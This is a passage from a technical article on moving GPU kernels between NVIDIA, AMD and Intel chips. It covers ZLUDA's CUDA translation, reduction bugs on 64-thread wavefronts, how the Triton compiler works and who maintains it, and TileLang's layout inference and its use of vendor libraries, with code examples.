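ZLUDA works without the source code. On Linux, a user starts the program with a setting that loads ZLUDA's version of `libcuda` instead of NVIDIA's. When the program passes its GPU code to this library, ZLUDA compiles the PTX for the AMD chip and saves the result for next time. It forwards calls to cuBLAS and cuDNN to AMD's libraries. ZLUDA can't use NVIDIA machine code, so it can't translate programs that ship without PTX.

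ZLUDA also has to imitate undocumented NVIDIA functions, which its developers call the "Dark API". CUDA software reaches these functions through hidden tables of addresses in the driver. Pavlidakis and colleagues, who work on a competing product, argue that this makes interception fragile because NVIDIA can change the tables at any time. The risk is still real for a company that has to keep a service running. Such a company also faces a legal risk, because NVIDIA's licence term on translating compiled code applies most directly to this approach.

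ZLUDA has also lost its funding twice. Andrzej Janik began the project in 2020 for Intel's GPUs and abandoned it in 2021. AMD paid him to revive it around 2022 but stopped in 2024, then made him rebuild the code it had paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. A new sponsor, which he didn't name, began funding it in late 2024. In the June 2026 announcement of version 6, ZLUDA (2026), Janik wrote that this funding had ended too and that ZLUDA was again his weekend project.

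ZLUDA version 6 runs the 3D graphics program Blender and includes many fixes for PyTorch. It doesn't support AMD's data-centre GPUs, so for now it's of little use to companies that train or serve large models. ZLUDA's manual says Llama.cpp runs at native speed on supported cards if the user builds it to call cuBLAS. AMD's library then does the matrix multiplications, so the result is weak evidence of how fast ZLUDA's translated kernels are. Without cuBLAS, the program may run more slowly.

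### Moving a reduction from 32 threads to 64

A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as their sum. In a common CUDA method, each thread in a 32-thread warp starts with one number and adds the number held by the thread 16 places above it, using a shuffle instruction, which passes values between threads. It then does the same at distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, thread 0 holds the sum of all 32 numbers and writes it to shared memory. A second round adds up the sums from all the warps.

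On a GPU with 64-thread wavefronts, the same five steps leave the sum of threads 0 to 31 in thread 0 and the sum of threads 32 to 63 in thread 32. Whether the final answer is right depends on which threads write their sums. The table shows the results when 256 threads each hold the number 1, so the correct total is 256.

| How the programmer wrote the kernel | Total on 64-thread wavefronts | What happens |
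|---|---|---|
| First distance is 16; one thread in every 32 writes | 256 | Threads 0 and 32 of each wavefront both write |
| First distance is 16; one thread per warp writes, using CUDA's built-in `warpSize` | 128 | Only thread 0 writes, and half the numbers are lost |
| First distance is `warpSize`/2; one thread per warp writes | 256 | A sixth step adds the two halves |
| First distance is 16; eight blocks of 32 threads | 256 | Half of each wavefront is idle |

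The second version gives a wrong answer with no error message. It works correctly on NVIDIA's chips, where `warpSize` is 32, so a programmer would have no reason to suspect a problem before porting it.

The first version can fail too if a later step needs the sum in every thread. Suppose each group of 32 threads handles one row of a matrix and divides the row by its sum. The CUDA code copies the sum from thread 0 to the rest of the warp. On a 64-thread wavefront, thread 0's value reaches all 64 threads, so the second row gets divided by the first row's sum. A test in which both rows have the same sum would still pass. The programmer can fix the bug by limiting the shuffle to groups of 32 threads.

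Votes cause a similar error. CUDA's ballot function returns one bit per thread to show which threads meet a condition. If the code stores the result in a 32-bit variable, it loses the votes of threads 32 to 63.

The fourth version is correct but slow. Two blocks can't share a wavefront, so every instruction does useful work for only 32 of the 64 threads. A kernel limited by arithmetic could take about twice as long as one that fills its wavefronts. A simple sum would probably slow down less, because it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

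SCALE can treat each 64-thread wavefront as two separate 32-thread warps. Shuffles then stay within each half, so the first two versions both give 256 and each row gets its own sum. Spectral Compute's *Release 1.3.0* (2025) credits this feature with fixing many projects on chips with 64-thread wavefronts. The feature doesn't help the fourth version, whose blocks still fill only half a wavefront. AMD's MI455X avoids the problem because its wavefronts have 32 threads, but earlier data-centre chips such as the MI350X remain in use.

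### Why a correct translation can still be slow

The easiest way for a translator to preserve a program's results is to keep the way it computes them. The source code fixes the number of threads in a block, the size of the tiles and the number of buffers in shared memory, all chosen for an NVIDIA chip. A compiler can reorder instructions and use registers better, but it usually can't change the tile size, because the indexing, the shared memory and the launch settings all depend on it. After translation, the kernel from the 4096-cubed example still needs 192 KiB of shared memory, so it won't start on an MI350X.

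The best method can differ between chips as well. In many CUDA reductions, all threads add their numbers to a single memory location with atomic instructions, which keep simultaneous updates from overwriting each other. This code translates directly and gives the right total. But atomics are slow on the MI350X, and Zhang and colleagues made some kernels up to four times as fast by adding the numbers in stages in shared memory instead. Across whole training runs, their changes raised throughput by up to 1.5 times over the direct port. Part of that gain came from redesigning the models to use the chip's larger memory, so tuning the kernels alone would achieve less.

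Inline PTX is hardest to translate when it controls hardware that the other chip lacks. The changes listed in ZLUDA's *What's Changed* show how much the difficulty varies. Some instructions are only caching hints, which ZLUDA can ignore. Others need an exact replacement, and if ZLUDA lacks one, the kernel may not compile. ZLUDA also has a fallback that uses ordinary instructions to do the work of matrix instructions on two older generations of Radeon cards, which lack matrix units. The fallback gives correct results but loses most of the speed.

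A translator can only redirect calls to closed libraries such as cuBLAS to AMD's equivalents, so the program's speed depends on AMD's versions. AMD has no equivalent for some of NVIDIA's hundreds of specialised libraries, so somebody has to write the missing functions. ZLUDA's manual describes OptiX, NVIDIA's ray-tracing software, as an extreme case. OptiX has its own dialect of PTX and needs its own optimisations. ZLUDA once supported it but probably never will again.

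## How Triton turns one kernel into code for several GPUs

Triton is an open-source kernel language embedded in Python. The programmer writes operations on whole blocks of numbers, such as loading a 128 by 64 piece of a matrix, and the compiler works out what each thread does. It does this separately for each kind of GPU, so the same kernel can run in 32-thread warps on an NVIDIA chip and in 64-thread wavefronts on an AMD chip. Triton also makes tile sizes easy to change, whereas a translated CUDA kernel keeps the thread counts and tile sizes that its programmer chose for an NVIDIA chip.

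Philippe Tillet began Triton as a research project at Harvard. *Triton*, a 2019 paper by Tillet, Kung and Cox, describes a C-like language and its compiler. On a GTX 1070, a consumer NVIDIA card, Triton's matrix multiplications were generally as fast as cuBLAS's, and both exceeded 90% of the chip's peak on some tasks. cuBLAS was faster on some small matrices from transformer models because it split the sum over the inner dimension into chunks to create more parallel work. The researchers described their kernels as portable but ran all their experiments on that card.

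Tillet then joined OpenAI, which released Triton 1.0 in July 2021 with Python in place of C. OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021) reported that a 16-bit matrix multiplication written in under 25 lines could match cuBLAS. That version supported only NVIDIA's GPUs. Developers later rebuilt the compiler on MLIR, a framework for writing compilers. Superjomn's *OpenAI/Triton MLIR 迁移工作简介* explains that the rebuilt compiler has two main intermediate representations. One describes the computation without reference to hardware, and the other adds the details of a GPU.

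### A matrix multiplication in Triton

The kernel below multiplies two 16-bit matrices whose rows lie one after another in memory.

```python
@triton.jit
def gemm(a_ptr, b_ptr, c_ptr, M, N, K,
         BM: tl.constexpr, BN: tl.constexpr, BK: tl.constexpr):
    rows = tl.program_id(0) * BM + tl.arange(0, BM)
    cols = tl.program_id(1) * BN + tl.arange(0, BN)
    total = tl.zeros((BM, BN), dtype=tl.float32)
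    for start in range(0, K, BK):
        ks = start + tl.arange(0, BK)
        a = tl.load(a_ptr + rows[:, None] * K + ks[None, :],
                    mask=(rows[:, None] < M) & (ks[None, :] < K), other=0.0)
        b = tl.load(b_ptr + ks[:, None] * N + cols[None, :],
                    mask=(ks[:, None] < K) & (cols[None, :] < N), other=0.0)
        total = tl.dot(a, b, total)
    tl.store(c_ptr + rows[:, None] * N + cols[None, :], total.to(tl.float16),
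             mask=(rows[:, None] < M) & (cols[None, :] < N))
```

Launching the kernel starts a grid of instances, each of which computes one tile of C. For the 4096-cubed multiplication with 128 by 128 tiles, the grid is 32 by 32. `tl.program_id` returns an instance's position in the grid, and the first two lines of the body turn this into the tile's row and column numbers.

The first `tl.load` combines the row numbers with positions along K to form a block of addresses, one for each element in a slice of A. If BK is 64, the block has 8,192 addresses. The mask marks which addresses fall inside the matrix. If M is 1,000, the last tiles cover rows 896 to 1,023, and 24 of those rows don't exist. The load puts zeros in their place, which add nothing to the sums, and the mask in `tl.store` keeps the kernel from writing the missing rows to memory.

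`tl.dot` multiplies the two slices and adds the product to the running totals. At these sizes, that line performs about a million multiply-adds. In CUDA, the programmer would have to divide them among warps, choose the matrix instructions and arrange the numbers in registers as those instructions require. The Triton kernel has no code for managing threads, shared memory or barriers.

Reductions are just as short. OpenAI's release post includes a softmax kernel, which turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers that add up to one. Each instance loads one row into a block of 1,024 and uses `tl.max` and `tl.sum` on it. The example matrix has 931 columns, so the load fills the 93 spare places with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The compiler generates the exchanges between threads to match the chip's warp width, so the programmer can't make the mistake that caused a CUDA reduction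 to lose half its numbers on 64-thread wavefronts.

Each side of a block has to be a power of two. The compiler uses this to produce efficient vector instructions, according to the Intel paper *Xe-Forge* (Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The rule also excludes some good tile sizes. AMD's hipBLASLt can compute a result in tiles of 192 by 256, but a Triton programmer has to use 128 or 256 in place of 192, or build the tile from two blocks.

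### From blocks to threads

When a program first calls the kernel, Triton reads the Python function's syntax tree and converts it into Triton IR, the hardware-independent representation. PyTorch published the output of each stage for a kernel that adds two vectors in blocks of 1,024 elements. In that kernel's Triton IR, a load is still one operation on 1,024 addresses. The block size and data types are already fixed, so changing either requires a new compilation. The compiler also records facts about the arguments, such as that an address is divisible by 16, which can allow wider loads later.

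The next representation, TritonGPU IR, gives each block a layout that specifies which thread holds which elements. In PyTorch's example on a V100, the block has 1,024 numbers, and the layout assigns four consecutive numbers to each thread across four warps of 32 threads. This pattern covers 512 numbers, so it repeats once to cover the block, and each thread handles eight numbers. With the same settings on a chip with 64-thread wavefronts, the pattern would cover the whole block without repeating, and each thread would handle four.

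The compiler picks these layouts so that the hardware can merge the reads of neighbouring threads. A CUDA compiler has much less freedom to do this because the source already specifies what each thread reads.

Matrix units need their inputs in a particular arrangement, which is often inefficient for loading from memory. The compiler therefore gives the inputs and result of `tl.dot` special layouts, with different versions for NVIDIA's Tensor Cores and for AMD's two families of matrix instructions. It then adds conversions between layouts. Many of these go through shared memory and take time, so a separate pass (one stage of compilation) removes the avoidable ones. AMD's backend runs this pass at least three times.

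On NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, the compiler usually puts the inputs to a matrix multiplication in shared memory. It works out when the program needs each block and lets two blocks use the same space if those times don't overlap.

The compiler also has to add barriers, which make threads wait for each other. In the method that Tillet and colleagues describe, the compiler goes through the program and keeps a list of everything written to shared memory since the last barrier. If the next operation reads something on the list, the compiler inserts a barrier before it and clears the list. The compiler also keeps a list of reads, which it uses to prevent a thread from overwriting data that another thread still needs.

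The loop in the kernel above loads two slices and then multiplies them, without overlapping loading and multiplication. The compiler adds the overlap through software pipelining. The code it generates starts the first few loads before the loop, and inside the loop it requests a later pair of slices while the matrix units multiply the current pair.

A Triton programmer sets the number of pipeline stages, which controls how far ahead the kernel loads data. The kernel with 256 by 128 tiles would run on an MI350X with three buffers, but four don't fit. The programmer can request fewer stages on the AMD chip without changing the kernel's code, though the same setting can produce a different number of buffers on different backends.

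### Where the compilation paths split

After these steps, the compiler converts the kernel to LLVM's intermediate representation. For NVIDIA's GPUs, LLVM then produces PTX for `ptxas` to translate. For AMD's GPUs, LLVM produces AMDGCN, AMD's assembly language, and assembles it into a binary. Intel's backend converts the kernel to SPIR-V, a Khronos standard for passing GPU programs between compilers, and the Intel Graphics Compiler compiles the SPIR-V into a binary. Intel uses the same tools for SYCL, according to *Triton Compiler for Intel GPUs*, a presentation by Intel engineer Tiotto.

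Triton users with NVIDIA GPUs still need NVIDIA's closed-source `ptxas` and driver. But compiling a Triton kernel for an AMD chip doesn't use NVIDIA's compiler or produce any PTX, so NVIDIA's licence term on translating compiled code doesn't apply.

Compilation differs between chips well before Triton generates PTX or AMDGCN. All targets share the Python front end, but each chip maker has its own compilation pipeline in a directory for third-party code (Leon, 2025). AMD's pipeline, for instance, uses shared passes to arrange memory accesses and remove layout conversions, and adds its own passes for matrix instructions, pipelining and instruction order.

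| Part of the compiler | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Python and producing Triton IR | Common code | Common code | Common code |
| Simplifying Triton IR, merging memory accesses | Mostly common passes | Mostly common passes | Common passes with Intel's changes |
| Threads that run together | 32 | 64 or 32, depending on the chip | 16 or 32 |
| Instructions for `tl.dot` | Tensor Core | Matrix Core | XMX, Intel's matrix engine |
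| Loading ahead | Asynchronous copies to shared memory on newer chips | AMD's own pipelining pass | Prefetching into cache |
| Final steps | PTX, then `ptxas` | AMDGCN, then LLVM's assembler | SPIR-V, then Intel's graphics compiler |

The pipelining step works differently on Intel's GPUs. They have no direct path from off-chip memory to shared memory, so copying slices there ahead of time would gain little. They have instructions that load a rectangular block straight into registers, and others that fetch a block into the cache in advance. Intel's engineers reused Triton's pipelining pass but replaced the copy to shared memory with a prefetch into cache.

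Triton saves the compiled kernel so that later runs can skip these stages. It stores each version under a key that depends on data types, constants, compiler options and the GPU's architecture and warp size, as Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) explains. The cache also contains a file for each intermediate stage, so an engineer whose kernel is slow on an AMD chip can compare these files with the NVIDIA versions and see where they diverge.

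### What the programmer still chooses

The programmer chooses the block sizes, the number of warps per instance and the number of pipeline stages. The best values depend on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Triton has an autotuner to help find them, but the programmer must give it a list of combinations that includes good values for each chip.

Triton also leaves it to the programmer to divide work between multiprocessors. The kernel above assigns tiles in simple grid order, whereas OpenAI's example groups neighbouring tiles to make better use of the L2 cache. A grouping that works well on an NVIDIA chip may work less well on the MI350X, which has several separate L2 caches.

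Some settings apply to only one maker's chips. AMD's backend accepts a target number of concurrent wavefronts and a preferred matrix instruction size. On Intel's chips, a programmer may also need to select a register file mode. These settings don't change a kernel's results, but tuning for several makers gives a team more code to maintain.

How a kernel describes its memory accesses can matter even more. The example above uses a block of separate addresses, which could point anywhere. To use Intel's block-loading instructions, the compiler has to prove that the addresses form a regular rectangle, and it can't always do so. Masks make this harder because the compiler may have to generate separate versions of the loop with and without them.

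Instead of separate addresses, a Triton kernel can use a tensor descriptor, which states the starting address, the shape and the spacing between rows. Tiotto reports that on Intel's chips, matrix multiplications with separate addresses run at about 40% of the speed of those with descriptors. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's own AI chip, reports that separate addresses are still the most common style, even for regular blocks. Many existing kernels will therefore run on Intel's GPUs but need rewriting to run well.

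FlexAttention, a PyTorch interface for defining variants of attention, has this problem in its backward pass, which computes gradients for training. The backward pass uses separate addresses, while the forward pass, which computes a model's output, uses descriptors. Intel is working with PyTorch's developers to change the backward pass.

### Kernels that PyTorch generates

Most people who run Triton kernels never write one. When a user calls `torch.compile`, a part of PyTorch called TorchInductor takes a record of the model's operations, combines those that can run together and generates Triton code tailored to the model's data types and matrix shapes.

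Tiotto's example is a function that adds two 128 by 256 matrices and replaces negative results with zero. TorchInductor turns this into one Triton kernel, which loads the two inputs, does both operations and stores the result. With two separate kernels, the first would write the sum to memory and the second would read it back, so the GPU would move five matrices instead of three, each 131 KB at 32 bits per number. The example runs on an Intel GPU, and the only Intel-specific part of the user's code is the device name, `xpu`.

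This arrangement helps companies that compete with NVIDIA. PyTorch's built-in library has more than 540 operations, including a core of almost 200, according to Zhu and colleagues. A chip maker that builds a Triton backend can get many of these operations, and many combinations of them, without writing each kernel by hand. Intel added such a backend in PyTorch 2.4, first as a prototype, according to the *Intel GPU Enabling Status and Feature Plan*. Intel still had to write key operations in SYCL, because PyTorch doesn't use TorchInductor when a user runs a model without `torch.compile`.

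TorchInductor doesn't use Triton for everything. When it autotunes a matrix multiplication, it may choose a vendor library's kernel instead. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, uses `torch.compile` for the simpler layers and specialised kernels for attention. Its default attention kernel on AMD GPUs is also in Triton, but engineers at IBM wrote it by hand, as *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes.

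### Who maintains Triton

OpenAI develops and maintains the main version of Triton, according to *FBTriton Infra*, an account by Meta's engineers on PyTorch's site. The project's rules appear in *Governance Structure*, a page in the documentation for Triton-Ascend, a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Module maintainers look after parts of the code, core maintainers are responsible for the whole project, and a lead core maintainer decides when the others can't agree. Under the rules, maintainers may put their own work ahead of reviewing other people's, so contributors can't count on prompt reviews.

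The NVIDIA and AMD backends are in Triton's main repository, and the January 2026 release notes for Triton 3.6 have a section for each. NVIDIA is building a second backend based on its CUDA Tile system, according to NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*. Intel maintains its backend in a separate repository, runs more than 20,000 test cases on it there, and ships it with PyTorch.

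OpenAI's control of Triton worries some outsiders. Lattner (2025), whose company sells a competing system, argues in *What about Triton and Python eDSLs?* that OpenAI has little reason to optimise Triton for chips it doesn't use, and that other AI labs depend on a competitor's priorities. Meta keeps a separate version, fbtriton. Its engineers write that the main version can't accommodate all their feature requests, hardware-specific optimisations and urgent fixes.

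Triton's open licence lets other companies maintain their own versions, so OpenAI can delay their changes but can't block them. Maintaining a separate version still takes a lot of work. Meta uses AI agents to sort OpenAI's changes into large, low-risk batches and riskier chains of changes that have to be merged together. Meta's engineers warn that a risky change, such as a new version of LLVM, can slow down training or subtly affect a model's quality even though the code still compiles. They test every change on small kernels, but they have the resources to run full production workloads only on request.

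No neutral foundation hosts Triton, either. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Helion as a Foundation-Hosted Project* (2026) reports that Meta transferred Helion, a higher-level kernel language, to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. It lists PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray as projects the foundation already hosted, but not Triton.

### What experts can't control

In Triton source code, the programmer distinguishes only between off-chip memory and blocks on the chip. They can't specify whether a block is in registers or shared memory, which thread holds an element, or where a barrier goes. Plain Triton also has no direct way to assign different jobs to the warps in a thread block, which FlashAttention-3 does on Hopper. The compiler has to find such arrangements.

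Triton's compiler doesn't always find the right optimisations for each GPU. AMD's backend has an experimental option that reorders instructions specifically for attention kernels, because the default order doesn't suit them all. On Intel's GPUs, FlexAttention needed so many registers that Intel's low-level compiler had trouble keeping data from spilling into slower memory. Triton programmers can adjust the block sizes and other settings of such a kernel, but they may have to wait for a better compiler to fix a problem that a CUDA programmer could address by reorganising the kernel by hand.

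Lattner made two further criticisms in March 2025 that now look too strong. He wrote that Triton isn't useful for inference, where efficiency matters most, but vLLM has since made a Triton attention kernel its default on AMD's GPUs. He also wrote that Triton doesn't work with profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, but Spoczynski and colleagues describe a tool, TritonForge, that uses Nsight Compute's measurements to improve Triton kernels. It is harder to connect those measurements to a line of Python after the compiler has rearranged the code.

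His point about new hardware is more convincing. A Triton kernel written for NVIDIA's A100 may need a different structure to use the H100's asynchronous units well, and the compiler can't always make that change for the programmer. Two extensions, Gluon and Meta's TLX, give experts more control over layouts and the timing of loads, but code that relies on one chip's features is harder to move to another.

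## How TileLang compiles kernels, and what it leaves to vendor libraries

TileLang is a newer Python-based kernel language for programmers who want more control than Triton gives them. The programmer describes how data flows through the kernel and says whether each tile goes in shared memory or registers. The compiler then assigns elements to threads, arranges the data, selects instructions and overlaps loading with arithmetic. Programmers can override these choices with annotations.

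Lei Wang, Yu Cheng and a third developer wrote most of the first version of TileLang under Professor Zhi Yang at Peking University, partly during an internship at Microsoft Research. They released it as open source in January 2025, according to the project's documentation, *Tile Language*. The group had already built two projects on Apache TVM, an open-source compiler framework for machine learning. TVM users traditionally described a computation and then wrote a separate schedule, a list of instructions for making it fast. In the TVM forum thread *Phasing out Legacy Components*, one of the developers said that schedules were a poor way to describe kernels such as FlashAttention. The group therefore added a notation that let them write TVM's intermediate representation in a style similar to Triton's.

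### A matrix multiplication in TileLang

This kernel does the same job as the Triton example.

```python
@tilelang.jit
def gemm(A, B, BM: int = 128, BN: int = 128, BK: int = 64,
         fp16: T.dtype = T.float16):
    M, K, N = T.const("M, K, N")
    A: T.Tensor((M, K), fp16)
    B: T.Tensor((K, N), fp16)
    C = T.empty((M, N), fp16)
    with T.Kernel(T.ceildiv(N, BN), T.ceildiv(M, BM), threads=128) as (col, row):
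        a = T.alloc_shared((BM, BK), fp16)
        b = T.alloc_shared((BK, BN), fp16)
        total = T.alloc_fragment((BM, BN), T.float32)
        T.clear(total)
        for k in T.Pipelined(T.ceildiv(K, BK), num_stages=3):
            T.copy(A[row * BM, k * BK], a)
            T.copy(B[k * BK, col * BN], b)
            T.gemm(a, b, total)
        T.copy(total, C[row * BM, col * BN])
    return C
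```

`T.Kernel` sets the grid size and the number of threads per block. The two `T.alloc_shared` lines reserve shared memory for a slice of A and a slice of B, 16 KiB each. `T.alloc_fragment` puts the running totals in registers, a choice Triton leaves to its compiler.

The fragment belongs to the whole thread block, but each thread can use only its own registers. The compiler must therefore divide the fragment's 16,384 totals among the block's 128 threads, which gives each thread 128 totals. This number is the same on an NVIDIA chip, where the block has four warps of 32 threads, and on an AMD chip, where it has two wavefronts of 64.

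In the loop, each `T.copy` specifies the corner of a tile in the large matrix and the buffer to fill. The kernel has no blocks of addresses and no masks, so the compiler must handle tiles that extend past the edge of the matrix. `T.gemm` multiplies the two slices and adds the product to the totals, and `T.Pipelined` is a request for the compiler to overlap the copies with the multiplications.

Programmers can also work on single elements. For example, to replace negative results with zero, they can loop over `T.Parallel(BM, BN)` just before the final copy and apply `T.max` to each total. The compiler splits the loop among the threads. An optional line, `T.use_swizzle`, changes the order in which the kernel assigns tiles to blocks so that neighbouring blocks share more data in the L2 cache.

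TileLang detects whether the computer has an NVIDIA, AMD, Apple or Huawei device and compiles for it, so the code doesn't name a chip. PyTorch uses the device name `cuda` for AMD's GPUs too, so even the script that calls the kernel can stay the same when a user moves from NVIDIA to AMD.

### From Python to CUDA C++ or HIP

TileLang parses the Python function into a syntax tree and converts it into TVM's intermediate representation. A series of passes then replaces the operations on whole tiles with loops, memory accesses and instructions for individual threads. In a simplified example from Wang and colleagues, these passes turn the 128 by 32 slice of A into a flat buffer of 4,096 numbers in shared memory, and the tile of C into an array of 128 numbers in each thread.

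Each tile operation comes with one function that determines which data layouts the operation needs and another that generates the detailed code. A copy, for instance, becomes a loop in which each thread moves eight 16-bit numbers at a time.

In its last stage, TileLang generates C++ source code, in CUDA for NVIDIA GPUs and in HIP for AMD GPUs. Engineers can print and read this code, which helps when a kernel is slow. Because it generates C++, TileLang normally needs a CUDA C++ compiler as well as `ptxas` on NVIDIA GPUs, so it uses more of NVIDIA's software than Triton does. On AMD GPUs, neither TileLang nor Triton needs any NVIDIA software.

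In May 2026, TileLang's developers moved the project to TIRx, a newer TVM representation. Apache TVM describes TIRx as a way to keep up with new hardware. Programmers can use a new instruction directly at first, then turn it into a reusable tile operation once they know how best to use it.

### How the compiler infers layouts

A layout is a function that maps an element's position in a tile to its place in memory. If a slice of A has 64 numbers per row and the kernel stores it row by row, the element in row i and column k goes to position 64i + k. For a fragment, the function returns the index of the thread that holds the element and the element's position among that thread's values.

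Storing a slice row by row can be slow because NVIDIA's GPUs divide shared memory into 32 banks, each four bytes wide, and threads that need different addresses in the same bank have to take turns. A row of 64 16-bit numbers fills each bank once, so all the numbers in a column are in the same bank. By default, TileLang stores the inputs to `T.gemm` in a swizzled layout, which reorders the contents of each row differently to spread a column over several banks.

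Matrix instructions restrict the choice of layout much more, because each one requires particular threads to hold particular numbers. Wang and colleagues build a full layout by repeating the instruction's pattern. In their example, the pattern gives one warp a 16 by 16 piece of an input. Repeating it gives the warp a 32 by 16 piece, and four warps together cover 128 by 16.

Operations that share a buffer must use the same layout for it. TileLang chooses layouts for the strictest operations first. `T.gemm` has the highest priority because the matrix unit supports few layouts. Adding or scaling individual elements works with almost any layout, so these operations come last. At each priority level, the compiler works out as many layouts as it can from those it has already fixed, then moves to the next level.

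For example, suppose a matrix multiplication produces a 4 by 4 result C, and the kernel then adds a bias D, with one value for each row. The matrix instruction spreads C over eight threads, two entries each. Numbering the threads row by row gives this arrangement:

| Row of C | First two entries | Last two entries | Bias value that both threads need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thread 0 | Thread 1 | D[0] |
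| 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 | D[1] |
| 2 | Thread 4 | Thread 5 | D[2] |
| 3 | Thread 6 | Thread 7 | D[3] |

The layout of C is already fixed, so the compiler fits D to it and gives each thread a copy of the value it needs. The four bias values take up eight registers, but no thread has to fetch its value from another. If the compiler had started with D and stored each value only once, half the threads would have had to fetch their value from a neighbour before adding it.

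The matrix instruction on another vendor's chip may spread C differently. The compiler then works out a different layout for D from the same source line. A CUDA programmer who wrote the layout by hand would have to find and change every line that depends on it.

Layout inference also helps with compressed models, which often store their weights as 4-bit numbers to reduce memory traffic. The kernel has to convert the weights to 16 bits before multiplying them. In TileLang, it can copy the compressed weights from shared memory into a fragment, convert them in a `T.Parallel` loop and pass the result to `T.gemm`, all without moving the weights out of registers. Wang and colleagues argue that this conversion is awkward in Triton, because the fastest versions need special conversion instructions and a data layout designed to match them.

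### One pipelined loop on three kinds of chip

The programmer gives `T.Pipelined` the number of stages. The compiler then finds the dependencies between operations and schedules the copies and multiplications in a way that varies with the hardware.

On NVIDIA's Ampere chips, TileLang's compiler loads data before it is needed, much as Triton's does, by inserting asynchronous copies and matching waits. These copies bypass the registers, which leaves more registers free for the running totals.

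For Hopper, the compiler restructures the kernel to use warp specialisation. It labels each statement as a producer or consumer based on which buffers the statement reads and writes, then uses thread numbers to assign the two groups of statements to different threads. The producers use Hopper's tile-copying unit, and the consumers run its matrix instructions in groups of four warps. The compiler decides where to put barriers by tracking how long the program will still use the data in each buffer.

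AMD's CDNA data-centre chips also have instructions that load data directly into shared memory. TileLang uses them with an instruction that makes a wavefront wait for its earlier transfers to finish. The AMD version therefore doesn't depend on the Hopper features that the MI355X lacks.

So the same loop can run on all three designs, but the programmer still has to choose a number of stages that fits in shared memory. If the compiler keeps one pair of buffers for each stage, the kernel above needs 96 KiB, which fits on both a B200 and an MI350X. Larger tiles or more stages can exceed the MI350X's smaller shared memory. Programmers who don't like the compiler's schedule can specify the order of operations themselves.

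### Where the matrix multiplication comes from

On an RTX 3090, a consumer NVIDIA card, the fastest instruction for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers has about 16 times the throughput of the slowest. Wang and colleagues list 17.8 trillion operations per second for the ordinary instruction, 71.2 trillion for one that handles four pairs at once, and 284 trillion for the Tensor Core instruction. A TileLang programmer can request a specific instruction by inserting PTX or calling a C++ function, but that part of the kernel then works only on NVIDIA chips.

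`T.gemm` avoids this by choosing an instruction for the programmer. In the 2025 design, it did so by calling CUTLASS on NVIDIA GPUs and a combination of AMD's Composable Kernel library and hand-written HIP code on AMD GPUs. Unlike cuBLAS, CUTLASS and Composable Kernel come as source code, so TileLang could compile their routines together with the rest of the kernel.

TileLang source was portable because it relied on fast multiplication code that engineers had already written for each maker's chips. Anyone adding a new chip had to provide that code first. When a TileLang matrix multiplication was reported to match NVIDIA's library, part of its speed came from NVIDIA's own code.

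Wang and colleagues made the libraries the default so that TileLang could support new instructions quickly, but they point to two drawbacks. The CUTLASS routine moves data from shared memory to registers internally, so a TileLang programmer can't change the layout at that step. CUTLASS also relies heavily on C++ templates, which the compiler has to expand for each kernel, and this took about 90% of the compilation time for TileLang's CUDA code. The alternative was to write the multiplication in TileLang itself, which meant supporting every matrix instruction on every target. Wang and colleagues planned to build a library of matrix multiplication routines written this way and drop CUTLASS.

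The developers have since done part of this work. In November 2025, LeiWang1999 (2025), one of the original developers, merged a change that offered a second version of `T.gemm` but kept the first as the default. In the April 2026 edition of TileLang's *Tile Language*, a comment in the code example for version 0.1.9 still described `T.gemm` as calling either HIP code or NVIDIA's CuTe, which is part of CUTLASS. That spring, the developers added direct support for the matrix instructions of several more chips, including NVIDIA's older Turing generation, AMD's consumer GPUs and Apple's GPUs.

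Multiplication with sparse matrices, in which a fixed share of the entries is zero, took longer. A proposal by botbw (2026), in *[Backend] Refactor gemm_sp*, would delete the CUTLASS-based templates for these kernels and have TileLang generate the instructions. It was still awaiting approval in mid-May 2026. By November, the project's documentation no longer mentioned CUTLASS when describing `T.gemm`, only that it maps the operation to the chip in use.

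TileLang therefore depends less on vendor libraries than it did in 2025, although the libraries have been replaced one type of kernel at a time. Even without any library code, TileLang would still need the vendors' compilers to turn its generated C++ into machine code. Someone also has to add each new matrix instruction to TileLang, which NVIDIA's and AMD's engineers used to do.

### Suggesting tile sizes and filling in the rest

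Even with layouts and pipelining automated, a programmer still has to pick tile sizes, decide where each buffer goes and divide the work among warps. In a second paper, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wang and colleagues present tile recommendation, which suggests settings for these choices, and tile inference, which then works out whatever the programmer has left unspecified, including layouts, pipelining and instructions.

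The recommender ranks candidates without running them. For each one, it estimates the running time with a version of the roofline model:

time = max(traffic at each memory level ÷ its bandwidth, operations on each kind of unit ÷ its speed) + fixed overhead.

The memory levels are off-chip memory and the L2 and L1 caches. The units include the matrix units and the ordinary arithmetic units. In the 4096-cubed multiplication, loading was the largest term when the caches didn't help, and arithmetic was the largest when the L2 cache served most loads. Such a recommender would rank the second arrangement higher.

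The recommender considers only tile shapes that are multiples of the chip's matrix instruction and fit in its registers and shared memory. The programmer can accept the top suggestion, keep a few for timing on the real chip, or ignore them all. Timing is worthwhile because the model assumes that loading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, so the candidate with the best estimate may not be the fastest.

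Wang and colleagues use multi-head latent attention, an attention variant from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as an example. The kernel multiplies queries by a compressed store of keys and values to get scores, then multiplies the scores by the same store. The recommender puts the queries and the store in shared memory, keeps the scores in registers and gives each warp some of the columns. The second multiplication needs scores from every warp, so the warps must exchange them. Tile inference derives this exchange from the settings of the two multiplications. The programmer writes about 70 lines in total.

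The model's most valuable suggestions differed between chips. On NVIDIA's H100, most of the gain over hand-picked settings came from dividing work better among warps, and on AMD's MI300X it came from placing buffers better. The hand-picked tiles also didn't fit in the MI300X's shared memory, but the tiles the model chose did. A kernel that keeps its H100 settings on an AMD chip could therefore be slow or fail to run, even if the rest of its source is portable.

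### Which chips TileLang supports

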